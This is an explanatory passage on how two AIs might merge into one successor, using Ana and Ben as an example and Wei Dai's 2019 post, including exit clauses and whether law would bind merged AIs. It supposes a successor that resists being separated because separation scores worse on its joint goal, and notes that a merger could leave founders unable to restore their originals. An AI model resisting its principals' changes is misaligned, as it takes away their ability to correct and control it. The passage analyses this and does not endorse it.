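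A successor might also resist being separated. Suppose its current plans lead to an outcome that scores 6 on Ana's goal and 6 on Ben's, for a joint score of 6. If it pursued only Ben's goal, the scores would be 1 and 9, for a joint score of 5. Letting Ana leave would be worse by the joint goal, so the founders would have to build the successor to accept a departure anyway. They would also have to keep copies of the original AIs. In one merger outlined in the forum debates, both originals shut down after transferring all their resources. If their weights are lost too, neither founder can get its old AI back.

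An exit clause would let a principal change the successor, so Dai's doubt about mergers between AIs that humans can change and AIs that they cannot applies here too. The 2019 post also treats the ability to merge as important to an AI's competitiveness. If Ana insisted on an exit clause, she could merge only with partners who accept one too, and she might lose business to people who merge their AIs permanently.

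In the same post, Dai questions whether law would help. The economist Robin Hanson had hoped that robots would keep the peace among themselves using the same laws that protected people's property. Dai answers that AIs able to combine their goals would have no reason to use laws among themselves. Human business partners depend on contracts and courts when they split up, but after a complete merger there would be no second AI to hold the successor to its exit clause, so Ana and Ben would need some way to enforce it themselves.
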